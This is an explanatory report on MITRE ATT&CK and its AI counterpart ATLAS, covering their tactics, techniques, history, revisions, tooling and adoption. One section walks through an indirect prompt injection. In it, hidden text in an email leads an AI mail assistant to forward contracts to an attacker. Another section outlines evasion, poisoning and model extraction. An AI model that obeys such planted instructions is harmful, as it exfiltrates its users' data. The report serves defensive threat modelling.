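# MITRE ATT&amp;CK as a shared language for security, and whether MITRE ATLAS can repeat its success

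## What do ATT&CK and ATLAS describe?

MITRE ATT&CK is a free public catalogue of what intruders do inside computer networks. Its publisher, MITRE, is an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, work on the catalogue began in 2013 to support a research project on detecting intruders already inside a network. MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) applies the same design to attacks on AI systems. MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021) and describes its contents in a fact sheet as complementary to those of ATT&CK.

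Both catalogues address the problem that analysts can use different names for the same behaviour. Suppose two companies suffer the same kind of break-in. One reports that the intruder ran an encoded PowerShell command (PowerShell is a scripting tool that comes with Windows), while the other reports "fileless malware". A reader at a third company cannot quickly tell that both mean the same behaviour, and would struggle to count how often it appears across a thousand reports. If both companies write T1059, ATT&CK's number for running commands through a scripting tool, the reader can search, count and compare. MITRE (2026) called ATT&CK "a common language" for defenders when it announced an advisory council for the catalogue in February.

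MITRE arranges the entries in a matrix, a table with the attacker's goals across the top and the known ways of reaching each goal listed below it. ATT&CK has one matrix for enterprise networks and cloud services, one for mobile phones and one for industrial control systems such as those in waterworks. The Enterprise matrix is by far the largest and is usually what people mean by "ATT&CK".

### Tactics, techniques and procedures

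A tactic is an attacker's immediate goal, such as stealing credentials (account names and passwords), and each tactic is a column of the matrix. A technique is a way of reaching that goal. One technique for stealing credentials is to "dump" them, or copy them from where the operating system stores them. A sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique, such as dumping credentials from LSA Secrets, a protected store in Windows. A procedure is a documented use of a technique by a particular attacker or program. MITRE gives the example of an attacker who uses PowerShell to inject code into lsass.exe, the Windows process that checks logins, and then scrapes credentials from its memory.

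A procedure can involve several techniques, and a technique can serve more than one tactic, so the four terms do not form a strict tree. The lsass.exe example involves PowerShell, process injection and credential dumping, so it carries several technique labels. A stolen password can let an intruder into a network and can also give more rights once inside, so the same technique can appear under more than one tactic.

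The columns also have no fixed order. An older model, Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, describes an attack as a sequence of phases, but an intruder in ATT&CK may skip tactics or return to them because goals change during the operation.

MITRE attaches further records to the techniques:

- A group is a set of intruders whom analysts track under one name.
- Software covers malware and also legitimate tools that intruders misuse.
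- A campaign is a run of intrusions over a limited period with a common target or aim. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list new ones on attacks against US water utilities and on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.
- A mitigation is a measure that prevents a technique or makes it harder.
- A detection strategy describes how a defender could notice a technique in use. It draws on analytics, which give the detection logic, and on data components, which name the kind of record a defender needs, such as a log of every program that starts.

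### What defenders do with the labels

The links between these records make the catalogue useful in daily work. A bank that hears of a group breaking into other banks first needs threat intelligence, or collected and analysed knowledge of attackers and their methods. Much of this arrives as written reports, and somebody has to label each action they describe with a technique identifier. Practitioners call this mapping, and they map detection rules, tests and product features in the same way. Once the reports are labelled, the bank can list the group's techniques and compare the list with its own defences.

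That comparison is part of detection engineering, the work of writing, testing and maintaining the rules that raise alerts on attacker behaviour. Many of the rules run inside an endpoint detection product (EDR), software that records activity on computers and flags what looks suspicious. The bank might find that it has rules for 30 of the group's 40 techniques and report 75% coverage. Coverage is the share of techniques that an organisation or product claims to detect, block or test. The claim can be wrong, because a rule can exist and still miss the attack.

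To find out, the bank can call in a red team, people who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. A red team normally uses whatever methods work. If the bank wants to know how it would fare against this particular group, it asks for adversary emulation, a test that repeats the documented behaviour of a known attacker. The same identifiers can be used throughout the exercise, from the first report to the test results.

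### An ordinary intrusion in ATT&CK

The table below labels an invented but unremarkable break-in.

| What happens | ATT&CK label | Identifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An employee opens an email that poses as an invoice | Phishing (technique) | T1566 |
| The attachment starts a script | Command and Scripting Interpreter (technique) | T1059 |
| The intruder steals an administrator's password | Credential Access (tactic) | TA0006 |
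| The intruder logs in as the administrator | Valid Accounts (technique) | T1078 |
| The intruder moves on to a file server | Lateral Movement (tactic) | TA0008 |
| The intruder gathers files on the server | Data from Local System (technique) | T1005 |
| The files leave the network | Exfiltration (tactic) | TA0010 |

Tactic identifiers begin with TA, and technique identifiers begin with T alone. A sub-technique's identifier adds a dot and three more digits to the technique's. The rows for the password theft, the move to the server and the final transfer list only a tactic because this short account has too little detail to show how the intruder did those things. An analyst with the logs could choose a technique for each, and probably a sub-technique.

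The labels omit who the intruder was and how much damage followed, and the same seven rows would fit many other intrusions. That generality makes them useful for counting and comparing intrusions.

### An attack on an AI assistant in ATLAS

A company's staff might use an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to read incoming mail and send replies. Because it can send mail, the assistant is an AI agent, a system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or running code. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) point to the reduced human oversight of such systems as an opening for attackers.

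An attacker sends an employee a message with instructions hidden in white text on a white background, so the employee doesn't see them. The instructions are for the employee's AI assistant to find recent contracts and forward them to an outside address. When the employee later asks for a summary of the inbox, the model processes the hidden text along with everything else, and the assistant sends the contracts out.

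This is a prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in text that an AI model reads so that the model acts against its operator's or user's wishes. In the ATLAS data file for July 2026, MITRE (2026) numbers LLM Prompt Injection AML.T0051 and separates several forms. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the system as a user. The email is an example of the indirect form, AML.T0051.001, in which the model picks up the instructions from another data source. The assistant's use of its mail tool on the attacker's behalf is AI Agent Tool Invocation, AML.T0053. The loss of the contracts falls under ATLAS's own Exfiltration tactic, AML.TA0010.

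Unlike in the first intrusion, the attacker stole no password and installed no malware. The employee only asked for a summary, and the assistant took only actions that the company had allowed. An EDR product on the employee's computer might well detect nothing unusual, since it is routine for an approved program to send mail.

Prompt injection is a fairly new concern, and ATLAS also covers attacks on older kinds of AI, such as malware scanners and face recognition:

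- Evasion (AML.T0015) means giving a model an input crafted so that it misjudges what it sees, for example a malicious file altered until an AI-based scanner passes it.
- Poisoning (AML.T0020) means tampering with the data from which a model learns, so that the finished model makes errors or behaves in ways the attacker chose. The effect can outlast the attacker's access to the data.
- Model extraction (AML.T0024.002) means copying a private model by sending it a great many queries, collecting the answers and training a second model to give the same ones.

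MITRE tags each technique with the kinds of system it applies to. Evasion carries only the tag for predictive AI, which sorts or scores its inputs. Prompt injection carries the tags for generative and agentic AI, and poisoning and extraction carry all three.

### Where the two catalogues overlap

ATT&CK and ATLAS overlap heavily. Of the 16 tactics in the July file, MITRE cross-references 14 to ATT&CK. Every technique in the invoice example also has a counterpart in ATLAS: Phishing is AML.T0052, Command and Scripting Interpreter is AML.T0050, Valid Accounts is AML.T0012, and Data from Local System is AML.T0037. An analyst could describe that whole intrusion in ATLAS labels without mentioning AI. ATLAS repeats these entries because someone who wants to steal a model may well start by phishing an employee who has access to it.

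The two tactics that ATLAS does not share with ATT&CK are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers the ways of gaining access to a model, which range from knowing its internals completely to using a product that contains it. AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on the model. An attacker can build a stand-in for the victim's model and practise on it offline until an attack works, before attacking the real one. The victim is unlikely to notice the practice because none of it touches the victim's systems.

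The parts of ATLAS borrowed from ATT&CK can become outdated when ATT&CK changes. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The July ATLAS file still has a single Defense Evasion tactic, linked to the old ATT&CK number. ATT&CK has also begun to cover AI, supposedly the subject of ATLAS, and its October release includes techniques that MITRE describes as "AI-focused and AI-enabled".

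### How large the catalogues are

ATT&CK's size is easy to state because MITRE publishes the totals with each release. Version 20 came out on 13 October 2026. The size of ATLAS is harder to state. Cunningham and Dotter report that it has moved to monthly releases, whereas ATT&CK comes out twice a year, so any figure that a vendor copies onto a web page soon goes out of date. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, for instance, gives 84 techniques and 42 case studies, which was the count in November 2025. Writers also differ on whether "techniques" includes sub-techniques.

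The July data file has 16 tactics. The best recent technique count comes from an archived copy of the May file, in which MITRE (2026) lists 101, apparently without sub-techniques. In August, EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff, gave totals of 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. Its 170 probably includes sub-techniques, which would mean there are around 70 of them. The technique figures could be off by a few because MITRE revised some entries between May and July.

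| | ATT&CK Enterprise, version 20 (October 2026) | ATLAS (mid-2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tactics | 15 | 16 (July) |
| Techniques | 227 | 101 (May) |
| Sub-techniques | 479 | about 70 (estimate) |
| Mitigations | 44 | 35 (August) |
| Detection strategies | 703 | – |
| Groups | 178 | – |
| Software | 842 | – |
| Campaigns | 57 | – |
| Case studies | – | 57 (August) |

ATT&CK has 706 techniques and sub-techniques, roughly four times as many as ATLAS. It has almost the same number of detection strategies. The ATLAS column has dashes because MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for September of that year, when ATLAS had 33 case studies, give totals only for tactics, techniques, sub-techniques, mitigations and case studies.

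The table shows 57 campaigns and 57 case studies, but the matching counts are a coincidence and the two kinds of record are not equivalent. An ATT&CK campaign describes what intruders did to real victims. An ATLAS case study breaks one attack into techniques, and that attack may be a real incident or an exercise by researchers. EC-Council and Vectra AI both call the case studies "real-world", but that description doesn't fit the whole set.

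### Three tests of comparison

People could rely on a short catalogue and ignore a long one, so three tests are more useful than size for judging whether ATLAS can do for AI security what ATT&CK did for network security.

One is uptake, or how widely people use the catalogue in their own work. Good evidence would be vendors labelling alerts with ATLAS identifiers, or analysts putting them in incident reports without MITRE's prompting. An identifier is no better than a plain description if only its author recognises it, so uptake matters more for a vocabulary than for most tools. This is a network effect, meaning that a standard becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it.

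ATT&CK also grounds its techniques in observed attacks through procedure examples. The ATLAS counterparts are its case studies and its technique maturity field, where MITRE states how strong the evidence is that a technique is in use. A defender with a limited budget needs to know whether criminals use a technique or whether it has so far worked only in a laboratory.

The last criterion is whether each framework has changed how people test. For ATT&CK, the obvious place to look is the ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's public tests of security products against emulated attackers. For ATLAS, the question is whether people who test AI systems choose or run their tests differently because of it, or only add its identifiers afterwards to tests they would have run anyway.

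## How was ATT&CK built, and what earns a technique a place in it?

ATT&CK started as a working aid for exercises on MITRE's own network. In 2010 MITRE set up a research environment called FMX (Fort Meade Experiment) at its site in Maryland. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, revised 2020), which is MITRE's own account of how it designed the catalogue, calls FMX a "living lab". Researchers there could install monitoring tools on a live part of the corporate network and try out ways of detecting intruders. They assumed that an intruder had already got in, and from time to time one team played the intruder while another hunted for it in the data. MITRE judged the work by how well the defenders detected documented attacker behaviour, so it needed a written record of that behaviour.

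*MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital for cybersecurity pros*, a Help Net Security interview with Adam Pennington, traces the catalogue to one exercise in 2013. Pennington recalls that the observers noticed the red team wasn't behaving like real intruders. They asked it to change its methods, but the two sides had no shared terms for what should change. The observers turned to real attacks recorded on honeypots (decoy systems that attract intruders), and the teams planned their operations around those attacks. The exercise ended with an Excel spreadsheet of intrusion techniques.

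MITRE finished the first ATT&CK model, which dealt mainly with Windows, in September 2013 and published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. Inside FMX, the attacking team had used the model to write scenarios and the defending team had used it to measure progress. This probably explains much of the design, since each entry had to be something one team could carry out and the other could look for.

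### How the catalogue grew

MITRE began tracking groups and software in 2016. It added macOS, Linux and mobile phones in 2017, cloud services in 2019 and industrial control systems in 2020.

The tactics also changed. At first, Exfiltration covered both gathering files and removing them from the network. MITRE made Collection a separate tactic because the two actions happen at different times and defenders can detect them in different places. In the early tactics, MITRE also assumed that the intruder wanted to steal information. In 2019 it added Impact, which covers ransomware, disk-wiping and other attacks that damage data or make it unavailable.

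The table shows how the Enterprise matrix grew up to April 2026. The figures come from MITRE, except those for October 2024, which come from *Your ATs to Ts* (2025), a study that links ATT&CK techniques to tasks for securing the software supply chain.

| Date | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2015 | 96 | – | 96 |
| April 2018 | 219 | – | 219 |
| Early 2020 | 266 | – | 266 |
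| July 2020 | 156 | 272 | 428 |
| October 2024 | 203 | 453 | 656 |
| April 2026 | 222 | 475 | 697 |

The number of techniques fell in 2020 because of a reorganisation. Since then, the matrix has gained about three sub-techniques for every new technique, so it has grown mostly by adding detail.

### The attacker's point of view

Strom and colleagues name three principles behind the catalogue, one of which is that entries describe an attack as the attacker sees it. Many security models start instead from what the defender wants to protect or from a score for how serious a software flaw is.

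The argument for taking the attacker's view is that it gives defenders context. An analyst may get an alert that one program has read another's memory, with no explanation of why that matters. An analyst who knows that intruders read the memory of lsass.exe to get passwords, then use them to log in elsewhere, has an idea of where to look next.

### What counts as evidence

Another principle is empirical use, meaning that entries should reflect what attackers do. Most of the evidence comes from public reports on advanced persistent threats, groups that pursue chosen targets over long periods. MITRE also draws on conference talks, blogs, social media and malware samples.

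The paper lists questions for judging a report, including whether its source has been reliable before, whether other sources corroborate it, whether it states its gaps and whether it contains spelling mistakes. The 2020 revision also rules out leaked and classified material as a basis for threat intelligence. Analysts shouldn't fill in missing details, however likely they seem. For example, web traffic normally goes to port 80, but if a report says only that malware used web traffic, the analyst shouldn't record the port.

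The evidence for a technique can fall into four categories:

- **Reported:** a public source describes attackers using the technique.
- **Reported, non-public:** private sources describe its use, and public sources show at least that the technique exists.
- **Underreported:** attackers are probably using it, but the evidence is circumstantial, perhaps because the people who know can't reveal their sources.
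- **Unreported:** no source, public or private, describes attackers using it. A red team may have published the method, and MITRE judges how useful it would be and how likely attackers are to adopt it.

Most of ATT&CK is based on real-world observations, as MITRE says, but the last category allows techniques that nobody has seen an attacker use.

Strom and colleagues say that ATT&CK's method can produce a useful catalogue even where hardly any intelligence on real attackers exists, but that the result is not an ATT&CK model. Their example is building automation, which includes the systems that run heating and lifts. By that standard, a catalogue of attacks on AI would need a separate name for as long as most of its entries came from researchers.

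### How specific an entry should be

The remaining principle concerns the level of detail. Strom and colleagues place ATT&CK between broad models, such as the Cyber Kill Chain, and databases of individual exploits (code that takes advantage of one software flaw). A defender who knows that an intruder has reached the "control" phase still doesn't know which log to read. An exploit database helps a defender identify the flaw to fix, but contains little about why an intruder would exploit it or what they would do next. A technique such as credential dumping covers many tools, yet is specific enough for a defender to work out which records would reveal it.

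New behaviour can enter the catalogue as a technique, as a sub-technique or as an addition to an existing entry. The paper illustrates the choice with SQL injection, an attack on websites that keep their data in a database. If a site passes whatever a visitor types into a form straight to the database, an attacker can type database commands in place of a name, and the database will run them. Strom and colleagues call this a predominant vulnerability in web applications, but decide against giving it a technique of its own. They reach that decision in steps:

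1. **What is the attacker's goal?** The commands could serve many goals, including stealing data and staying in the system. The documented cases mostly involve getting in through a public web server, and reports of intruders using the method inside a network are scarce. That places it under Initial Access.
2. **Does a similar technique exist?** SQL injection exploits a flaw in the code of a web application. ATT&CK already has Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190).
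3. **Would defenders do anything different about it?** Malicious input can reach the database in many ways, but web and database logs can reveal all of them, and careful programming prevents most. Separate entries for the variations would give defenders little.
4. **Where does it go?** It becomes a technical detail in T1190, and readers who want more can turn to catalogues of software weaknesses.

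Process injection, by contrast, has its own entry, with its variations as sub-techniques. In this technique, an intruder runs malicious code inside a legitimate program that is already running. It has its own entry because its variations share a core sequence of steps and defenders need live data on what programs do to one another to catch them, whereas related methods put a file on disk or change the system's configuration, which gives defenders other chances to notice them.

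SQL injection is very common but has no entry of its own in ATT&CK, so frequency alone doesn't earn an attack a place. Whether the attack needs a different defence seems to matter more. MITRE admits that the process is partly an art, and another team could reasonably make some of the decisions differently.

Many reports only show another group using a technique already in ATT&CK, and MITRE adds these as procedure examples. An example goes under a sub-technique if the report is detailed enough and under the parent technique if it isn't, but never under both.

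### What revision costs the users

MITRE has released a new version of ATT&CK every April and October since October 2020, according to its *Version History*. Pennington told Help Net Security that MITRE had tried shorter and longer intervals, and that six months suited both the companies that build ATT&CK into their products and the users who want new information fast.

People outside MITRE supply much of the material. MITRE credits about 60 people and teams for the April 2026 release, including staff at U.S. Bank and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. It also credits Blake Strom, the design paper's first author, who now works at Microsoft. MITRE makes the final decisions, since the advisory council has no governing authority over the catalogue.

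A new procedure example creates almost no work for users. Moving or renumbering an entry creates more, because their detection rules, reports and products already use the old label. Three recent revisions went well beyond adding examples.

**Sub-techniques (2020).** By early 2020 the techniques differed widely in breadth. Rundll32, a single Windows program that intruders misuse to run code, had an entry on the same level as Exploit Public-Facing Application, which covers almost any attack on a public server. MITRE reorganised the 266 techniques into 156, with 260 sub-techniques, and published the result as a trial version in March. The old version remained official for about three months so that users could plan the change. MITRE's *Updates July 2020* (2020) made the new structure official, with the number of sub-techniques now at 272. Rundll32, previously technique T1085, became a sub-technique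 of Signed Binary Proxy Execution (T1218). Anyone who had labelled a rule T1085 had to relabel it or keep using the old version.

**Detection strategies (version 18, October 2025).** MITRE replaced its earlier advice on detecting techniques with detection strategies and analytics. *MITRE releases ATT&CK V18 with major updates across enterprise, mobile, and ICS* (Cybersecurity Help, 2025) describes the earlier advice as single-sentence notes. Lex Crumpton, who leads this work at MITRE, called the change a "complete restructuring" (Beard, 2025, *MITRE plans to restructure threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework update*). By April 2026, the Enterprise matrix had 697 strategies and 1,758 analytics. The revision changed the advice attached to techniques, so it should have left most users' labels intact. The extra work probably fell on people whose software read the old notes.

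Until version 19 (April 2026), the Defense Evasion tactic covered both hiding from security tools and disabling them. MITRE then replaced it with Stealth, for hiding, and Defense Impairment, for attacks on the defences themselves. There is a good case for the split, since a defender needs different evidence to spot a malicious program that looks normal than to notice that an antivirus program has stopped working.

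The change also made older reports easy to misread. According to *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, a post by D3 Security, which sells software to security teams, Stealth now has Defense Evasion's old identifier, TA0005. If a bank's 2025 report uses TA0005 for an intruder who switched off the antivirus software, a reader who looks up the identifier today will find Stealth, although the behaviour now belongs under Defense Impairment. The identifier is clear only if the report also gives the ATT&CK version.

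Users had to do some of the conversion by hand. Elastic, which sells software for searching security records, explains in *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* how customers can find the rules they wrote themselves and assign new labels. Elastic's menus no longer offer labels from version 18 or earlier. No new threat prompted this work, and D3 Security noted that no adversary changed their behavior on April 28.

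MITRE sometimes restores techniques it has retired. According to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025), version 18 restored a mobile technique, the abuse of accessibility features, that had been out of use since version 7. Version 20 restored another that had last appeared in version 11. Restoring techniques is easy because MITRE keeps retired entries in its data files, which also helps people reading old reports.

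### Does the catalogue lag behind attackers?

The main objection to ATT&CK's method is that a catalogue of reported behaviour is always late. Before a technique can be added, an attacker has to use it, a victim has to notice it, someone has to publish an account and MITRE has to accept it. The next release may then be almost six months away.

Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, and that there are fewer reports on Linux and Mac systems than on Windows. A technique with few procedure examples may therefore be rare, or it may be one that victims seldom notice or disclose. These gaps also affect any coverage figure that an organisation calculates from the catalogue.

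To address the delay, Vishal Thakur of the software company Atlassian built PR3TACK, an open catalogue of plausible techniques that nobody has yet observed in an attack. Help Net Security's *PR3TACK preemptive framework maps threats before attackers use them* describes an early version, 0.1, with 17 tactics. Contributors explain how a technique would work, how feasible it is, what damage it could do and how to defend against it.

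Each entry gets one of three priorities. High priority requires working code that demonstrates the technique. Medium priority is for techniques supported by a technical argument that has not yet been validated, and low priority is for ideas from academic research or unfinished investigations. In one entry, an attacker becomes a trusted supplier to gain a long-term foothold in a company. The proposed defences are to check suppliers and audit purchasing.

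PR3TACK's materials also name working attacks that were supposedly not included in ATT&CK. One is Atom Table abuse, which misuses a store of text strings that Windows programs share. Another is the "kill-all-VMs" tactic of the Revix ransomware, which shuts down a victim's virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a shared server).

These examples give PR3TACK only limited support. Attacks that have already caused harm can show that ATT&CK is incomplete, but not that anyone can predict the next ones. ATT&CK may also cover a behaviour without giving it a separate entry. SQL injection, for example, has no entry of its own, and Atom Table abuse looks like a variety of process injection. PR3TACK will have a better case if attackers start using techniques it had already listed, but it is too new for anyone to have checked.

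MITRE replies that it doesn't always wait for a public incident. Its FAQ says it also uses published research on techniques close to what attackers commonly do, because new techniques "often get used in the wild quickly". For underreported incidents, it accepts circumstantial evidence from contributors who can't publish the details. Pennington adds that intruders' behaviour inside a network changes slowly, and that behaviours MITRE documented a decade ago still occur. If he is right, a few months' delay matters little for most of the catalogue. It matters more for new kinds of target, where defenders have few old reports to learn from.

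The reply answers part of the objection but makes it less clear what evidence supports a technique. Help Net Security, contrasting ATT&CK with PR3TACK, describes ATT&CK as a catalogue of techniques "confirmed in real intrusions", which is stricter than MITRE's own rules. If a technique's page has no procedure examples, a reader can't tell whether the evidence is private or doesn't exist. None of the technique fields listed in the 2020 paper records which of the four evidence categories applies. ATLAS has a technique maturity field for this purpose.

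## Why did vendors, analysts and governments adopt the same vocabulary?

Analysts had several ways of describing attacks before MITRE published ATT&CK in 2015. The best known was the intrusion kill chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin proposed in 2011 in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*. They divided an intrusion into seven phases: reconnaissance (choosing and researching a target), weaponization (packing malicious code into a file), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. They argued that an intruder has to complete all seven, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. In a campaign they use as an example, the intruders have a previously unknown exploit, but the defenders stop them by blocking delivery.

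The model helps a defender decide where to put defences, but it is of little use for describing an intrusion, because its last phase, actions on objectives, covers nearly everything that happens after the intruder controls a first computer. In the invoice break-in from the start of this report, that phase would include the password theft, the administrator login, the move to the file server, and the gathering and removal of files. Two analysts could describe very different intrusions using the same seven phases.

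This was partly deliberate. Hutchins and his co-authors wanted defenders to catch intruders earlier, and they criticised a model from the security company Mandiant for concentrating on what happens after the break-in. MITRE recommended kill-chain analysis in July 2012, but its Fort Meade exercises dealt mainly with the part of the attack that the kill chain covered in a single phase.

MITRE also had an older catalogue, CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification), which the US Department of Homeland Security first released in 2007. CAPEC lists ways of exploiting weaknesses in software, such as SQL injection. MITRE's *ATT&CK Comparison* recommends CAPEC for training developers and testing applications, and ATT&CK for comparing network defences and hunting for intruders. CAPEC can show a programmer how someone might attack a web form, but it is much less help with the invoice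 break-in, where the intruder spent most of the time logging in with a real password and copying files.

Security companies also had their own names for attacker actions. These worked well enough for a customer who bought everything from one company, but a customer with products from three had to work out which alerts described the same action. None of the three companies had much reason to adopt a competitor's terms.

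### The arithmetic of a shared list

If 20 organisations use private labels and want to read one another's reports, each pair needs a translation between its two sets of labels, which makes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 translations. If all 20 map their labels to one shared list, they need only 20 mappings. For 100 organisations, the difference grows to 4,950 translations against 100 mappings. A newcomer to the group of 20 would need 20 new translations without the list but only one mapping with it, so each adopter makes the list more attractive to the next.

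The list saves early adopters no work until a fourth organisation joins, assuming that a mapping takes as much effort as a translation and that everyone applies the labels in the same way. Two organisations make two mappings to replace one translation, and three make three mappings to replace three translations. Four organisations make four mappings to replace six translations.

The network effect can therefore explain why ATT&CK kept spreading once it had a following, but not why its first few users adopted it. They must have found the catalogue useful for some other reason. The network effect also can't explain why ATT&CK spread rather than another list, since any shared list would have brought the same benefit.

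### What each party gained

Vendors wanted a third party to confirm their claims. *MITRE's ATT&CK finds a home in the cybersecurity community* (Route Fifty, 2017) described how Endgame, which sold endpoint protection, asked MITRE to attack its product the way APT3, a known intrusion group, would. Endgame then announced that it had stopped the simulated attack before any theft or damage. Lyndon Brown, its director of corporate development, said that a vendor's own claim differed from a third party's validation of it. MITRE later turned such exercises into its public product tests.

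The labels were also good for marketing. In 2020 McAfee advertised its cloud security product as the first of its type to tag events with ATT&CK techniques. That claim would have been pointless unless customers already knew the name, so it is also slight evidence of demand. Companies can also earn a reputation by contributing, since MITRE credits outside contributors by name with each release. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research programme funded by its member organisations, sells sponsorship of a workshop in Singapore as a way to appear as a "thought leader and investor" in the ATT&CK community.

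A shared vocabulary makes vendors' products easier to compare with cheaper ones, which is a drawback for vendors but helps buyers. Strom and colleagues list comparing similar products before a purchase as one use of ATT&CK.

Buyers could also use the catalogue on their own. Roberto Rodriguez, then a senior threat hunter at the bank Capital One, told Route Fifty that he gave each technique a risk score and coloured the matrix to match. He could then see critical areas that the bank had not been considering, and he had specific figures to discuss with its leadership. This worked whether or not other banks used ATT&CK, which suggests how the catalogue could attract users before it was widely adopted.

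Analysts benefited mainly because other people could reuse their reports. In ATT&CK's early years, a team of four at MITRE read public reports and indexed the groups, malware and techniques in them, so people who used those reports later did not have to interpret the prose again.

However, the labels do not identify the attacker, because many groups use the same techniques. Strom and colleagues advise against attributing an attack based on techniques alone.

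A government agency that publishes a warning doesn't know which security products its readers own, so it needs terms that don't belong to any one vendor.

### Free data and the tools built on it

ATT&CK is open to any person or organisation, as CISA's *Best Practices for MITRE ATT&CK® Mapping* points out. MITRE's licence permits commercial use without a fee as long as copies include its copyright notice and the licence text, so a vendor can build the whole catalogue into a product without negotiating a contract.

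MITRE publishes the ATT&CK catalogue as data files that programs can load. The *ATT&CK Specification Overview* sets out the rules for these files, which build on STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence. Software that already reads STIX can load much of a new release automatically, although people still have to deal with changes such as the split of Defense Evasion.

Four free tools show what developers did with the identifiers:

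- Navigator, from MITRE, displays the matrix and lets users colour and annotate the cells, for instance to show gaps in their detection rules.
- Sigma is an open format for detection rules, which users convert into the query language of whatever product they own. Authors can tag a rule with the technique it detects, for example attack.t1059.
- Atomic Red Team, started by the security company Red Canary, is a library of small tests arranged by technique. A defender can run one and see whether an alert appears.
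- Caldera, also from MITRE, runs sequences of techniques automatically on computers that the user has chosen for a test.

A defender who finds T1059 in a report can look for Sigma rules with that tag, run the Atomic Red Team tests for the same number and colour the technique's cell in Navigator to show the result. The developers of these tools had to agree on little besides the number.

Cells in the ATT&CK matrix are easy to colour, but the Center for Threat-Informed Defense concluded from a case study of 144 Sigma rules for Windows logs that ATT&CK mappings alone don't show how deep or how good the detection is.

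### CISA's guidance and advisories

CISA began publishing instructions for applying ATT&CK labels in June 2021. Eric Goldstein, then a senior official at the agency, presented the guide in *CISA Releases Best Practice Guidance to Help Organizations Map Adversary Behavior* (2021) as support for "robust, contextual bi-directional sharing of information". Sharing in both directions matters because CISA depends on companies to report what they see, and it can combine their reports more easily if they use the same labels.

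CISA was already using ATT&CK in many of its own alerts and advisories. According to WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, CISA uses the resulting mappings to profile adversaries and analyse trends in their activity. The labels also help readers of the advisories. A small utility with no threat analysts can take the ATT&CK identifiers from an advisory and search for them in its security product or a free collection of rules.

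In January 2023, CISA updated the ATT&CK mapping guide and urged the security community to use ATT&CK as a common language for analysing threat actors (CISA, 2023). On 1 March it released Decider, a free tool for people who struggle to find the right label. Decider asks a series of questions about what the attacker did and leads the user to a tactic, technique or sub-technique, as Bonnie Limmer explains in *Helping Cyber Defenders "Decide" to Use MITRE ATT&CK*. The guide and the tool suggest that many analysts found mapping hard.

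CISA's support was only partly independent of MITRE, which runs HSSEDI, a research centre owned by CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security. CISA coordinated the 2023 update of the guide with HSSEDI, and MITRE (2023) reports that HSSEDI also developed Decider with the ATT&CK team. The advice may still be right, but CISA's recommendation and MITRE's own promotion of ATT&CK are not independent pieces of evidence for its quality.

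### How many organisations use it?

In the most detailed adoption survey, from 2020, McAfee and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, surveyed security leaders and analysts at 325 companies in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, each with at least 1,000 employees. TechTarget's *Mitre ATT&CK* names the researchers as graduate students Jasdeep Basra and Tanu Kaushik.

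More than 80% of the companies used ATT&CK, and 63% of respondents used both the Enterprise and cloud matrices. The most common use McAfee reports was finding gaps in security products, at 57%, and 54% used it to model threats. But about 45% named poor compatibility with their security products as their greatest challenge, and 43% had difficulty mapping events to tactics and techniques. Only 49% were highly confident that their products would detect the techniques in the cloud matrix.

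The headline figure calls for some care because the sample left out small companies, and "use" could mean anything from daily work to one planning exercise. McAfee was also selling a product with ATT&CK labels at the time, and its publicity exaggerated at least one result. According to a highlight at the top of the announcement, 81% of respondents encountered ATT&CK techniques in their cloud systems on a "regular—even daily—basis", but the text below shows that the 81% includes people who encountered them once a year. The complaints are probably more reliable than the praise, since McAfee had less to gain from them.

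Later evidence is thinner. In its 2026 announcement of the Advisory Council, MITRE cites a 2022 survey in which more than 80% of North American organisations called ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security strategy. MITRE attributes the survey to an independent industry analyst but doesn't name the analyst or give the sample size. The figure measures how important people thought ATT&CK was, so it can't show whether use had risen since 2020.

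*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) gives the widespread adoption of ATT&CK as one reason that threat intelligence has become standard in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, alongside better vendor products and more sharing between organisations. Crowley surveyed 444 people for the SANS Institute, a training organisation, and found that 80% of respondents used threat intelligence in their operations, though only about 150 people answered the detailed questions on threat intelligence and technology. The link to ATT&CK is his interpretation of the trend, not a count of ATT&CK users.

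The surveys consistently show that ATT&CK is very common among larger organisations, but they don't show how much those organisations do with it. Another paper from this year, *Using MITRE ATT&CK® as an Operational Framework*, is about teams that struggle to get beyond "static documentation exercises". Crowley, who wrote it for SANS with a sponsor's support, means teams that understand ATT&CK but don't use it to decide which detections to build or to check their defences.

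### Who pays and who decides

The US government pays for most of what MITRE does, and governments also fund work related to ATT&CK. HSSEDI, which built Decider, is federally funded. An Australian government sponsor supported a project to identify the most critical techniques and link them to the country's official security manual, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report*.

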